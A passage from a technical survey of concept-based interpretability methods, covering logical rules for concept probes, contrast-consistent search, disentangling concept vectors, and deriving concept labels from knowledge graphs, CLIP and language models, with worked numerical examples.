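Most of the gain on digits came from training the network to make confident predictions. When Xu and colleagues replaced the semantic loss with an older penalty on uncertain predictions, the network still reached 96.27% with 100 labels. Committing to one class for every unlabelled image probably works well here because images of the same digit resemble each other. The 100 labels also don't include the 10,000 images that Xu and colleagues set aside for validation. Someone with only 100 labels in total would have little data for choosing the weight of the penalty.

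These networks could also change their activations during training, whereas a probe on a frozen network can only draw better boundaries between existing activations. The figures therefore don't apply directly to concept vectors.

Rules that connect different concepts also make it possible to infer something about one concept from the label for another. Label spreading passes labels between examples with similar activations, but a rule can pass them between concepts within a single example. RevelioNN's *Advanced Usage* illustrates such rules with pictures of geometric shapes. The concept "hexagon-star" applies exactly when a picture contains both a hexagon and a star, and two further concepts combine other shapes in the same way. With five basic shapes and three combinations, there are 256 possible sets of answers, of which only 32 satisfy the rules. If somebody labels a picture "hexagon-star: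 yes", the labels for "hexagon" and "star" must also be "yes". A "no" is less informative, because it means only that at least one of the two shapes is missing.

### Ontologies and mapping networks

An ontology is a set of concepts together with logical statements about how they relate. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) connected an ontology of trains to networks that classify simple drawings of trains. In this ontology, for example, a passenger car is a wagon with at least one circle inside, and any train with both a passenger car and a reinforced car is a war train. War trains and empty trains together make up "type A". They trained three networks, each on 25,000 images to recognise one such type, and each was about 99% accurate.

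They then trained small probes, which they call mapping networks, to predict 11 concepts from the activations of each main network. Each mapping network learned one concept from 800 labelled images, with another 200 for validation, and had either a single unit or three layers of 10, 5 and 1 units. Mapping networks were usually most accurate for concepts relevant to the main network's task, meaning those that can help establish the answer under the ontology's rules. "Has an open-roofed car" was irrelevant to all three types, and no mapping network predicted it well.

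De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also trained separate networks to recognise the most accurately predicted concepts directly from the images. The mapping networks usually did better, especially with few labels. This advantage came from the activations, not the ontology, because each mapping network learned its concept separately. A logic program applied the rules only afterwards, to combine the predicted concepts into a justification for the main network's answer.

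Agafonov and Ponomarev's *RevelioNN* is a software library that can also use the rules during training. Its "simultaneous" mapping network takes activations from many layers of the main network. It reduces each layer's activations to a short list of numbers, combines the lists into a shared representation and predicts all the concepts from that. Because one network makes all the predictions, the semantic loss can compare them. The user writes out the ontology's rules, and the software compiles them into a form that doesn't require listing every combination of answers. This matters for larger ontologies, since 40 concepts have about 1.1 trillion combinations.

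Agafonov and Ponomarev report "good results" when only some of the images have labels, but give no figures. The closest measured evidence is therefore the gains on digits and clothing, which come from a single rule about task labels. Measuring the value of an ontology would require training the same mapping network with and without the rules, using different numbers of labelled images. It would also require comparing the rules with a penalty that only encourages confidence, since that penalty accounted for most of the gain on digits.

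### Contrast-consistent search

A rule can also replace labels entirely during training. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) trains a probe on a language model's activations to separate true statements from false ones without truth labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search, uses only the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

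The method starts with a list of yes-or-no questions and writes out each one twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The language model processes both versions, giving activations $z^+$ and $z^-$. A probe could easily tell these apart by detecting the word "yes", so Burns and colleagues subtract the average of all the "yes" activations from each $z^+$ and the average of all the "no" activations from each $z^-$. They also rescale each group by its spread. They then fit a linear probe $p(z)=\sigma(w\cdot z+b)$ by minimising the average over all questions of

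$$\bigl[p(z^+)-(1-p(z^-))\bigr]^2+\min\{p(z^+),\,p(z^-)\}^2 .$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Predicting 0.5 for everything would achieve this, so the second term requires one of them to be close to zero. For predictions of 0.6 and 0.7, the loss is 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45. For 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0.25. The loss is zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0, and the same is true of the semantic loss for "exactly one of two".

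The probe's final answer to a question is the average of $p(z^+)$ and $1-p(z^-)$. As with indoor and outdoor scenes, the loss stays the same if true and false are swapped, so the probe may mark false statements as true. Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. In practice, choosing between the two readings would require at least a little labelled data.

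On ten datasets and six language models, the probe was on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' direct answers. It was also half as sensitive to the wording of the question, and it stayed accurate when the prompt led a model to give wrong answers. As a measure of performance, these results are now mainly of historical interest because the models, which included T5 and GPT-J, all date from 2021 or earlier.

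Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) objected in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that nothing in the loss refers to truth. The probe could instead detect any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions a city. It would output 1 for the "yes" version and 0 for the "no" version if the question mentions a city, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question, and the probe's final answer would only indicate whether the question mentions a city.

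In the proof, the probe can be any function, but a linear probe can find such a property only if the activations encode how it combines with the answer, for instance by separating "city and yes" and "no city and no" from the other two combinations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. In one, they randomly added "banana" or "shed" to questions about whether film reviews were positive, and the probe often learned to detect the word instead of the sentiment. When the text included the opinion of an invented character called Alice, the probe often predicted her opinion.

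Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) address part of the problem in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They group similar activations and normalise each group separately before fitting the probe, which removes much of the effect of distractions such as the random word. They acknowledge that this doesn't separate what a model knows from what it represents somebody else as knowing, which is the difficulty with Alice.

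Labels address this more directly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text. Logistic regression on pairs of contrasting statements recovered the correct answers best. It uses the same kind of pairs as contrast-consistent search, but adds labels that mark which statements are true. The pairs may therefore be the most useful part of contrast-consistent search, even for people who have labels.

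Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to rankings, such as countries by size, in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*. They require comparisons between items to be consistent with each other, rather than requiring a statement and its negation to have opposite truth values. They adapt several ranking losses for this, including one with learned thresholds. Across several models and datasets, their probes ranked items at least as well as the same models did when prompted. The direction of a ranking remains ambiguous, since reversing it leaves all its comparisons consistent. A ranking of countries by population might also be just as consistent as one by area.

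### Keeping concept vectors apart

Prior knowledge can also be about the angles between concept vectors. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, neckties and moustaches both appear mostly on men. If the vectors for these two concepts are learned separately, they point in similar directions, and moving an image generator's activations along the necktie vector may also add a moustache.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, therefore train all the vectors together and penalise overlap. Let the rows of $C$ be the concept vectors, scaled to length 1. The entries of $CC^{\mathsf T}$ are then the cosines of the angles between them, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for right angles. The objective becomes

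$$\mathcal L_{\text{CAV}}+\alpha\,\lVert CC^{\mathsf T}-I\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{CAV}}$ is the loss for the pattern-CAVs and the second part adds up the squared cosines of all pairs. A pair with a cosine of 0.6 contributes 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, because it appears twice in the matrix. A pair with a cosine of −0.6 contributes the same amount.

For 40 attributes in CelebA, the method made the vectors almost exactly perpendicular within 300 training passes. On average, the vectors became only slightly worse at separating images with and without each concept, although separation worsened noticeably for "young" and improved for "pale skin". Erogullari and colleagues also tried values of $\alpha$ from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$. Between 0.0001 and 1, the vectors became perpendicular and separated the images slightly better than without the penalty. Much larger values made separation far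 worse, because the penalty then outweighed the concept labels.

A vector that separates examples well may still point in a poor direction, as the comparison of filters and patterns showed, so a test that uses the vectors is more informative. Erogullari and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs. They added a timestamp to 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. The network learned to rely on the timestamp. To correct this, they removed the part of the activations that lay along the timestamp vector.

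With the ordinary pattern-CAV, the correction helped a little on images that all had timestamps but considerably reduced accuracy on clean images. With the separated vector, the network did well on both. For this test, the researchers set $\alpha$ to 1 and gave selected pairs 100 times the weight of the others. The test favours the method because the timestamp and the box were separate objects that appeared together only by the researchers' design.

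Other concepts are related because of what they mean. CelebA's attributes include "no beard" and "goatee". Since a goatee is a kind of beard, one would expect the two vectors to point in partly opposite directions, but the penalty makes them perpendicular. Black, blond, brown and grey hair are also separate attributes, although one colour usually excludes the others.

"Dog" and "animal" are related even more closely. Suppose adding any animal to a picture shifts the activations by a vector $a$, and a dog shifts them by a further vector $b$, which is specific to dogs, perpendicular to $a$ and equally long. The vector for "dog" is then $a+b$, and its cosine with "animal" is 0.71. If the penalty keeps "animal" where it is and makes "dog" perpendicular to it, only $b$ remains of "dog". $b$ is a reasonable vector for what distinguishes dogs from other animals, but not for dogs. If the network's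 output responded equally to all animals, its sensitivity to $b$ would be zero, even though adding a dog would raise the output.

Concepts with unrelated meanings don't always have perpendicular vectors. In the earlier example with activations $z_1=c+d$ and $z_2=d$, making the stripes stronger moves the activations along (1, 0), and making the background brighter moves them along (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away. If stripes and background have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance formula gives (1.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1), which are only 15 degrees apart. The penalty correctly moves them apart, but too far. If both vectors turn by the same amount until they are perpendicular, the error for the background grows from 11 to 26 degrees, while the error for stripes stays at about 19. A layer with thousands of activations has many more dimensions, so its vectors for unrelated concepts may be closer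 to perpendicular.

Predicting each activation from both labels at once would recover (1, 0) and (1, 1) exactly in this example. This needs images labelled for both concepts, as in CelebA, but assumes nothing about the angle. If one uses the penalty instead, Erogullari and colleagues' version can at least reflect known relations, because it weights each pair separately. The weight can be high for a pair such as "timestamp" and "box" and close to zero for "dog" and "animal".

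### Rules about the world and facts about the network

The rules in an ontology describe trains, photographs or statements, whereas a concept vector is meant to describe a network. A network can be wrong about the world, so a rule that is true of every photograph may be false of the network's representations. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) uses the example that the presence of a head should imply the presence of a person.

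Suppose a pedestrian-detection network often misses people standing behind cars. On those images, separately trained probes give 0.9 for "head" and 0.2 for "person" (invented numbers). The rule that a head implies a person then holds with a probability of only 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. This contradiction is useful because it suggests that the network detects the head but does not use it to detect the person.

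Now the investigator trains the probes with a penalty for breaking the rule. The "person" probe can follow the rule by using the activations that encode heads, so its prediction rises to 0.9. The main network is frozen, so it still misses the same pedestrians. But the probes' predictions now hide this error by making the network appear to represent the pedestrians correctly.

Something similar can happen in a network that makes hardly any mistakes. In *Ontology Concept Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, Ponomarev and Agafonov (2022) trained mapping networks on individual layers of networks that recognise type A trains. In a ResNet-18, the concept "has an empty wagon" became easier to extract up to layer 14 and harder after that, while the activations of the later layers matched "empty train" well. They suggest that the network uses the first concept to compute the second and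 then no longer needs it.

Every empty train has at least one empty wagon, by definition. If somebody enforced this rule in a late layer, the probe for "has an empty wagon" could improve by using the signal for "empty train". It would then be right about empty trains but no better at finding a single empty wagon among full ones. Its higher average accuracy would hide that the layer had lost much of the information. RevelioNN's simultaneous network partly avoids this because it can also use earlier layers, but it then shows less clearly where the main network represents each concept.

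A network may also have learned a relation that the ontology doesn't contain. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite found that their network for type C trains had learned the concept "long train", which is irrelevant to type C under the rules. Most of the type C trains in the data were long. An investigator looking for unwanted shortcuts would want to find this kind of relation. A penalty that assumed "long train" and "type C" were independent could hide the relation by pushing the two concepts' vectors apart.

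Contrast-consistent search makes a similar assumption. A statement and its negation can't both be true, but a language model may treat both as plausible when they appear in different sentences. The loss favours a probe that labels only one of them true, so the method is poorly suited to detecting whether the model contradicts itself.

### Checking rules after extraction

The alternative is to train the probes without the rules and then count how often their predictions break them. Lee and colleagues propose this kind of verification to find out whether a vision model has learned the right relations between concepts. It leaves contradictions visible, but some of them come from errors in the probes. Suppose the probes for "indoors" and "outdoors" are each wrong on 10% of images, independently. They will then break the rule "exactly one of two" on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of images, even if the network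 represents every scene correctly. If they are always wrong on the same images, they never break the rule, so a low rate of violations doesn't prove that the predictions are right.

Which images contain violations is more informative than how many violations there are. If "head without person" occurs mostly in images with parked cars, and the main network also misses pedestrians in those images, the contradiction probably comes from the network. Violations scattered across all kinds of images are more likely to come from noise in the probes. One can also train a second set of probes with the rule and look at the images where the two sets disagree most.

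Applying rules afterwards can also create concepts that the network doesn't represent. *ActivationReasoning*, a method by Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), uses a sparse autoencoder to find concepts in a language model, detects which ones are active in a text, and combines them using rules written by the user. If "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" are all active, a rule can add "Golden Gate Bridge", even if the autoencoder has no entry for it. This is useful for monitoring or steering the model, but the added concept comes from the rule, and the model itself may not have inferred it.

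The justifications that RevelioNN produces have the same limitation. In one example from the RevelioNN paper, *Retrospective Extraction of Visual and Logical Insights for Ontology-based interpretation*, the main network assigns a picture to class C1. The mapping network finds a star and an ellipse with probabilities above 0.999, and the ontology implies that any picture with both belongs to C1. The software therefore gives the justification a degree of belief of 0.99963. This figure reflects the mapping network's confidence about the shapes, and it would be the same even if the main network had chosen C1 for a different reason.

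Enforcing rules during training makes more sense when the aim is an accurate detector, for instance to sort images by concept, and it doesn't matter whether the accuracy comes from the network or the rules. An investigator looking for errors in a network should leave the rules out of the penalty, but can still save labelling work by applying them to the labels. If an annotator has labelled a photograph as showing a dog, it can also be labelled as showing an animal, whatever the network has learned. Separate probes trained on the completed labels can still contradict each other where the network's activations do. A knowledge graph, which stores many relations between concepts, can supply both the rules and further examples.

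## Taking concept knowledge from knowledge graphs and language models

Rules such as "every dog is an animal" are of little use without examples of dogs, and many concepts have no labelled examples. Knowledge graphs and models trained on captioned images already contain information about what people mean by these concepts. Knowledge graphs link concepts to each other and to pictures, while the models can score how well a picture matches a phrase. Either source can replace much of the labelling, but the resulting vector then represents the concept as that source captures it.

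### Examples from Wikidata and WordNet

Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, built a workflow around two knowledge graphs. WordNet, which linguists maintain, arranges more than 100,000 word meanings from general to specific. Wikidata describes over 100 million items and links them to Wikipedia articles and to Wikimedia Commons, an archive of free images. The workflow has four steps:

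1. The user enters a word and picks the intended meaning. For "house", the options include the building, the television drama, the style of music and the US House of Representatives.
2. The software shows some examples. If they are too narrow or too broad, the user moves up the hierarchy to "building" or down to "cottage".
3. The user can add sub-concepts, again picking a meaning for each.
4. The software collects images linked to the chosen item or to anything below it in the hierarchy. For text, it takes sentences from the concept's Wikipedia article and, if there are too few, from articles on its subclasses.

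The negative examples are images of unrelated things or random Wikipedia sentences. Tětková and colleagues trained CAVs and concept regions, usually on 200 positive and 200 negative examples. In the later layers of data2vec, an image network, both kinds of classifier labelled about 80 to 90% of unseen Wikimedia images correctly. On photographs from Pascal VOC, a hand-labelled collection, their accuracy was 65 to 85%, or 73 to 97% when the network had been trained further as a classifier. With only 30 or 50 positive examples, accuracy was lower and varied erratically between layers for some concepts.

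The directions were less stable than these accuracies suggest. When Tětková and colleagues drew new negative examples, the cosine between the old and new CAVs averaged 0.59 to 0.86 (angles of about 54 to 31 degrees), depending on the network and concept. When they took the positive examples from Pascal VOC instead of Wikimedia, the cosine was only 0.15 to 0.5 (81 to 60 degrees). Two such vectors can both work as filters that recognise cats and still give very different sensitivity scores. Pattern-CAVs might agree better, but nobody has tested them on these data.

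Tětková and colleagues also checked whether the vectors reflect the hierarchy. They took three sub-concepts at a time, such as two fruits and a sport, and looked for the two most similar CAVs. Two fruits or two motor vehicles were the most similar pair about 90% of the time, and two sports about 60%. They see this as evidence that networks organise concepts much as people do. Part of the agreement may come from how the images were retrieved. A concept's images include those of everything below it in the hierarchy, so related vectors can share training examples.

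### Learning a vector from a phrase

A knowledge graph can only supply pictures that somebody has already tagged, and Tětková and colleagues had to drop sub-concepts with fewer than 50 images. A vision-language model can score untagged pictures using only a phrase that describes the concept. CLIP, the most widely used such model in this research, contains one network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another that does the same for text. Training on captioned images brings the embeddings of matching images and texts close together. The match score for a picture and a phrase is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

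CLIP's embedding of "striped" can't serve directly as a concept vector for another network, whose activations have different meanings. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, get around this by using images that both networks can process. (LG stands for "language-guided".) They take $n$ unlabelled "probe images", compute CLIP's match score $s_i$ between each image and the phrase, and record the activations $z_i$ in the network under study. They then fit the vector $v$ that minimises

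$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{v\cdot z_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert z_i\rVert}-\tilde s_i\right)^2 .$$

Both networks stay frozen. The target $\tilde s_i$ is the match score after a correction, because cosines in the two networks have different typical ranges. To find the range in the network under study, Huang and colleagues compute the cosine between the activations of every pair of probe images. With $\mu_z$ and $\sigma_z$ for the mean and standard deviation of these cosines, and $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ for those of the match scores, the correction is

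$$\tilde s_i=\frac{s_i-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}\,\sigma_z+\mu_z .$$

Suppose the match scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the cosines in the other network average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A match score of 0.26 is two standard deviations above average, so it becomes 0.70.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on nine image classifiers and 468 concepts from Broden, with 1,000 probe images per concept. For ResNet18, ordinary CAVs classified 68.9% of test images correctly. Adding the match scores without the correction lowered accuracy to 67.2%, but adding them with the correction raised it to 74.9%. Averaging over several wordings of the phrase and giving some probe images more weight brought it to 77.5%. The total gain was smaller for VGG13, from 67.4% to 70.7%.

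These vectors were also trained on ten positive and ten negative labelled images for each concept, while the ordinary CAVs were trained on only those 20. The results therefore show that CLIP helps when labels are scarce, but not that it can replace labels. In a separate test without concept labels, Huang and colleagues described 40 classes of objects and animals with phrases based on Wikipedia. The 100 images that scored highest on each vector included 73 to 86% of the 50 images that CLIP matched best, compared with 5% for random vectors. The vectors had clearly learned to reproduce CLIP's choices, but the test did not check whether those choices were correct.

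### What a match score measures

A label between 0 and 1 can record an amount, a confidence, a share of votes or typicality, but a score for how well an image matches a phrase is none of these. CLIP's embedding describes the whole picture, so a busier background can lower the score for "striped" even if the stripes stay the same. The wording of the phrase also affects the score. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) give the example of a bird without a grey breast. A person asked whether the bird has one would answer 0, but a model that outputs continuous scores may give 0.2 because the bird has a blue breast or a grey head.

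Huang and colleagues argue that match scores contain more information than yes-or-no labels because the scores reflect how strongly the concept is present. This is hard to confirm because they chose the images with the highest and lowest scores as probe images, which left few intermediate cases where degree would matter.

A match score isn't a calibrated probability either. If a score is calibrated, the concept applies to 70% of the images that receive 0.7. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) measured calibration error, which is 0 for perfect calibration, on four image datasets. The error was between 0.77 and 0.89 for LaBo, a concept bottleneck model that uses CLIP's match scores as its concepts, and between 0.02 and 0.04 for their own model, which learned from 340 labelled examples.

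The concepts apply in only 12 to 22% of cases, and LaBo's errors are close to those from giving every image a probability of 1. These errors may therefore depend mostly on how the researchers converted cosines to probabilities, and a few labels would be enough to find a better conversion. Errors in the order of the scores are harder to fix. Depending on the dataset, an image with the concept scored higher than one without it only 57 to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correction Huang and colleagues use for the scale does not change this order.

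### Giving less weight to uncertain concepts

An analyst can test thousands of concepts at once by specifying them with phrases instead of labelled images. But a regression that explains a network's output with so many concepts may give large weights to irrelevant ones by chance. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) introduces U-ACE, a method that estimates how uncertain each concept's scores are and shrinks the weights accordingly.

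For each concept, they list CLIP's match scores for all the probe images and find the vector in the frozen network that reproduces the list best. The angle $\alpha$ between the two lists measures the misfit. It is 0 for a perfect fit and close to 90 degrees if the activations contain nothing that follows the scores. For an image with match score $\cos\theta$, Piratla and colleagues take the plausible range to be from $\cos(\theta+\alpha)$ to $\cos(\theta-\alpha)$. Since

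$$\cos(\theta\pm\alpha)=\cos\theta\cos\alpha\mp\sin\theta\sin\alpha ,$$

the middle of this range is $m=\cos\theta\cos\alpha$ and the error is $s=\sin\theta\sin\alpha$. If the match score is 0.25 and the fit is good, with $\cos\alpha=0.95$, then $m=0.24$ and $s=0.30$. With a poor fit of $\cos\alpha=0.5$, $m$ drops to 0.13 and $s$ rises to 0.84.

A linear regression then predicts the network's class score $y_i$ from the vector $m_i$ of all the concept scores for image $i$. With $\varepsilon_k$ for the average error of concept $k$, the most probable weights minimise

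$$\sum_i\left(y_i-w\cdot m_i\right)^2+\gamma\sum_k\varepsilon_k^2\,w_k^2 .$$

This is ridge regression with a separate penalty for each concept. If the errors in the example were typical, the penalty on the poorly fitting concept would be 7.7 times as strong. Like other regressions, the method needs more probe images than activations. Otherwise, the fit is usually exact and all the errors are zero.

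Piratla and colleagues used U-ACE to explain a scene classifier in terms of 730 concepts, and compared its ranking of the concepts by importance with the ranking from a regression on human concept labels. They measured differences in rank as a share of the whole list. For the 20 concepts that mattered most according to the human labels, the average difference was 0.09 on one set of probe images and 0.11 on another, or about 66 and 80 places. Two other methods based on CLIP differed by 0.16 to 0.20. Switching between the two sets of probe images changed U-ACE's rankings by 0.19 on average, those of the other CLIP methods by 0.32 and 0.33, and those of the regression by 0.41. U-ACE was therefore more stable than its own reference, but this doesn't show that its rankings are correct, because shrinking the weights makes even incorrect results steadier.

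In another test, Piratla and colleagues looked for known shortcuts in an object classifier, such as using a door to recognise a doormat. The concepts were 2,020 words from annotators' notes. The known shortcut was among U-ACE's top 50 concepts for 36 of 40 classes, compared with 31 and 29 for the other CLIP methods. They did not measure how many of the other top-50 concepts were false alarms. They also acknowledge that U-ACE does not account for gaps in CLIP's knowledge. The angle $\alpha$ measures how well the network reproduces CLIP's scores, so it can be small even when CLIP consistently scores a concept wrongly.

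### Language models that propose the concepts

U-ACE still needs a list of candidate concepts. Feng and colleagues let a language model suggest them while building a concept bottleneck model, for instance one that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital. The language model serves as a prior, because its general knowledge makes some concepts more likely candidates than others. Their method, BC-LLM, starts with a few concepts in the form of yes-or-no questions and repeatedly tries to replace one of them:

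1. It drops one question and splits the examples at random into two halves, $A$ and $B$.
2. In half $A$, it finds the key phrases that best predict what the remaining questions miss. The language model reads these phrases and proposes ten new questions, such as whether the patient has a history of kidney disease.
3. The language model answers the new questions for every example.
4. The outcomes in half $B$ decide whether a new question replaces the old one.

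With a single candidate, the probability of accepting it is

$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(y_B\mid y_A,\text{new question})}{p(y_B\mid y_A,\text{old question})}\right\},$$

where $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the outcomes in the two halves. If the new question makes the outcomes in $B$ a quarter as likely as the old one did, BC-LLM still accepts it 25% of the time. This helps the search escape dead ends, and the share of time that a question spends in the model indicates how certain its place is. Proposals based on no data would mostly be irrelevant, while proposals based on all the data would leave none for an independent check.

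Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the search settles on the most predictive sets of concepts as the data grow, even if the language model's prior is poor. This guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the language model's answers. If the model consistently misreads notes about drug use, the search will measure how predictive the misread version of the concept is.

On 37 tasks of telling related bird species apart, BC-LLM was right 68.0% of the time. The same kind of model reached 64.0% with concepts that a language model had proposed only once, and 65.8% with concepts that people had chosen and labelled, though the confidence intervals overlap widely. In a hospital study, Feng and colleagues added four concepts from doctors' notes to an existing model that predicted whether heart-failure patients would be readmitted. The chance that the model ranked a readmitted patient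 above one who was not readmitted rose from 60% to 64%. On a scale from 1 to 3, four clinicians rated the relevance of the concepts at 2.5 on average, and that of concepts from other methods at 2.1 or less.

BC-LLM searches for concepts that predict real-world outcomes. It could be used to study a frozen network by replacing those outcomes with the network's outputs, but Feng and colleagues did not try this.

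Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, train the model that makes the proposals. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, writes 16 descriptions of each unlabelled image, and a frozen CLIP model scores them. If $t$ is the embedding of a description, $e_x$ that of its own image and $B$ a batch of images that includes $x$, the score is

$$\log\frac{e^{\,t\cdot e_x/\tau}}{\sum_{x'\in B}e^{\,t\cdot e_{x'}/\tau}},$$

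with $\tau=0.07$. A description scores well if it fits its own image much better than it fits the others. Suppose "small bird" has a match score of 0.30 with its own image and 0.28 with each of three others, while "dark wing bars" has 0.27 with its own image and 0.13 with the others. The first description scores −1.18 and the second −0.34, so the more specific one wins despite its slightly lower match. Xiang and colleagues pair descriptions with very different scores, train the generator to prefer the better one in each pair, and repeat this for ten rounds.

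They trained S²COPE on 1,300 unlabelled nature photographs and tested it on eight datasets, including faces, skin lesions, CT scans and galaxies. For each dataset, they collected the generated phrases, scored how well each image matched each phrase, and fitted a linear classifier to the scores. The classifier was more accurate than four other concept-based methods on all eight datasets, by an average of 7.4 percentage points over the best of the four. Training the generator raised accuracy on nature photographs from 71.2% to 85.0%.

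High accuracy doesn't prove that the phrases describe the images correctly. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, suspect that a long enough list of concepts can preserve information about the class even if the concepts are meaningless. S²COPE also uses CLIP both to reward the phrases and to compute the scores for the final classifier, so a false phrase that CLIP associates with an image can succeed at both stages.

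An experiment on skin lesions provides better evidence that the phrases are meaningful. Many benign lesions in the data appear next to coloured calibration patches, and S²COPE produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" without any information about the patches. Xiang and colleagues used such phrases to find and remove affected training images, and 95.5% of the images they flagged contained a patch. They needed existing labels for the affected images to choose the relevant phrases. Pasting a patch onto a correctly recognised malignant lesion made the classifier label it benign 74.9% of the time before this filtering and 59.9% afterwards, so most of the problem remained.

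### Errors inherited from the helper model

Random errors in match scores partly cancel out when a vector is fitted to 1,000 images, but systematic errors do not. Suppose CLIP gives "striped" a high score for every photograph of a zebra, even a close-up of a hoof. A vector fitted to these scores points partly towards "zebra", so moving the network's activations along it raises the network's zebra score. An analyst would conclude that the network relies on stripes, even if it recognises zebras by their shape.

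This possibility makes one of Huang and colleagues' results hard to interpret. They also evaluated each vector by its cosine similarity to the gradient of a class whose name resembles the concept's. For ResNet18, the average similarity rose from 0.06 with ordinary CAVs to 0.25 with their method. The vectors may represent the concepts better, or they may have moved away from the concepts and towards the classes.

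Debole and colleagues compared the labels from three helper models with human labels on three image collections. In each cell, the first number is precision, the share of the helper's labels that were right, and the second is recall, the share of the correct labels that it found:

| Helper model | Rendered shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
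| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO was excellent on birds and poor on shapes, so a model that does well on one collection may do badly on another. Newer models may well do better, but an analyst would still have to check them on the images in question. Accuracy on the main task can't replace this check. In Debole and colleagues' later experiments, a bottleneck model trained on CLIP's scores for the rendered shapes reached 0.96 out of 1 on the task but only 0.57 on the concepts.

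A small set of human labels can show whether a vector has copied the errors of its helper model, such as CLIP. Suppose people label 200 images that weren't used to fit the vector, and CLIP disagrees with them on 40. If the vector matches CLIP on 35 of those 40 but matches the people on 150 of the other 160, it has probably copied CLIP's errors. If it matches the people on most of the 40, the network's activations have corrected those errors. A similar error rate in both groups suggests that the vector fits poorly or that the network doesn't represent the concept.

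If a concept applies to 5% of images, a random sample of 200 contains only about ten examples. Taking only CLIP's best matches would provide more, but would leave out the examples that CLIP misses, so the sample should cover the full range of match scores. It should also include images where the concept and the things it usually appears with occur separately, such as striped shirts and zebra hooves for the concept of stripes. Measuring the angle between the vector and a CAV trained on human labels is less informative, since Tětková and colleagues found angles of 60 to 81 degrees between CAVs from two sources of correctly labelled images.

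Training on the same labels can also correct the concept. Debole and colleagues trained their 2026 model on CLIP's image embeddings with 340 labelled examples and no match scores. Its concept score on the rendered shapes was 0.91, compared with 0.56 for LaBo. CLIP's image embeddings therefore contained much of the information missing from its match scores, and labels for less than 1% of the images were enough to recover it.

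## Spreading a few labels through a trained network's activations

Someone who has labelled 340 images for a concept often has thousands more without labels, and running those through the frozen network takes little compute. The unlabelled images can help if examples with similar activations tend to share a concept value. Suppose the activations of a photo collection form two separate clumps, and an annotator has marked one photograph in the first clump "striped" and one in the second "plain". If the assumption holds, each label can be extended to the rest of its clump, so two labels are enough for the whole collection.

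In *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues illustrate the assumption with two interlocking crescents of points, each with one labelled point. Some points near the tip of one crescent are closer to the other crescent's labelled point than to their own, so copying the nearest label mislabels them. But each crescent is an unbroken chain of close neighbours, and a gap separates the two, so a method that passes labels from neighbour to neighbour labels both correctly.

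### Label spreading

The algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, label spreading, works as follows:

1. Connect every pair of examples with a weight of $w_{ij}=e^{-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$. The weight is 0.61 if their activations are $\sigma$ apart and 0.01 if they are $3\sigma$ apart.
2. Divide each weight by $\sqrt{d_id_j}$, where $d_i$ is the sum of all the weights at example $i$. The results form a matrix $S$.
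3. Give every example one score for each concept value. In the starting table $Y$, a labelled example has a 1 for its own value, and all other entries are 0.
4. Repeat $F\leftarrow\alpha SF+(1-\alpha)Y$ until the scores $F$ stop changing, then give each example the value with the highest score.

Each round mixes the neighbours' scores with the original labels, and $\alpha$ sets the neighbours' share. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the scores converge to $(1-\alpha)(I-\alpha S)^{-1}Y$, which can also be computed directly. These final scores minimise the sum of two penalties, one for differences between the scores of connected examples and one for departures from the original labels.

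Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 3,874 images of the handwritten digits 1 to 4, with 4 to 50 of them labelled. It made fewer errors than a nearest-neighbour classifier and a support vector machine, both trained only on the labelled images. Zhou and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at 0.99 but used the best values of the other settings, such as $\sigma$, for each method, because they knew of no reliable way to choose them from so few labels. A user with ten labels would have the same problem and wouldn't know the best values.

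### A chain of four examples

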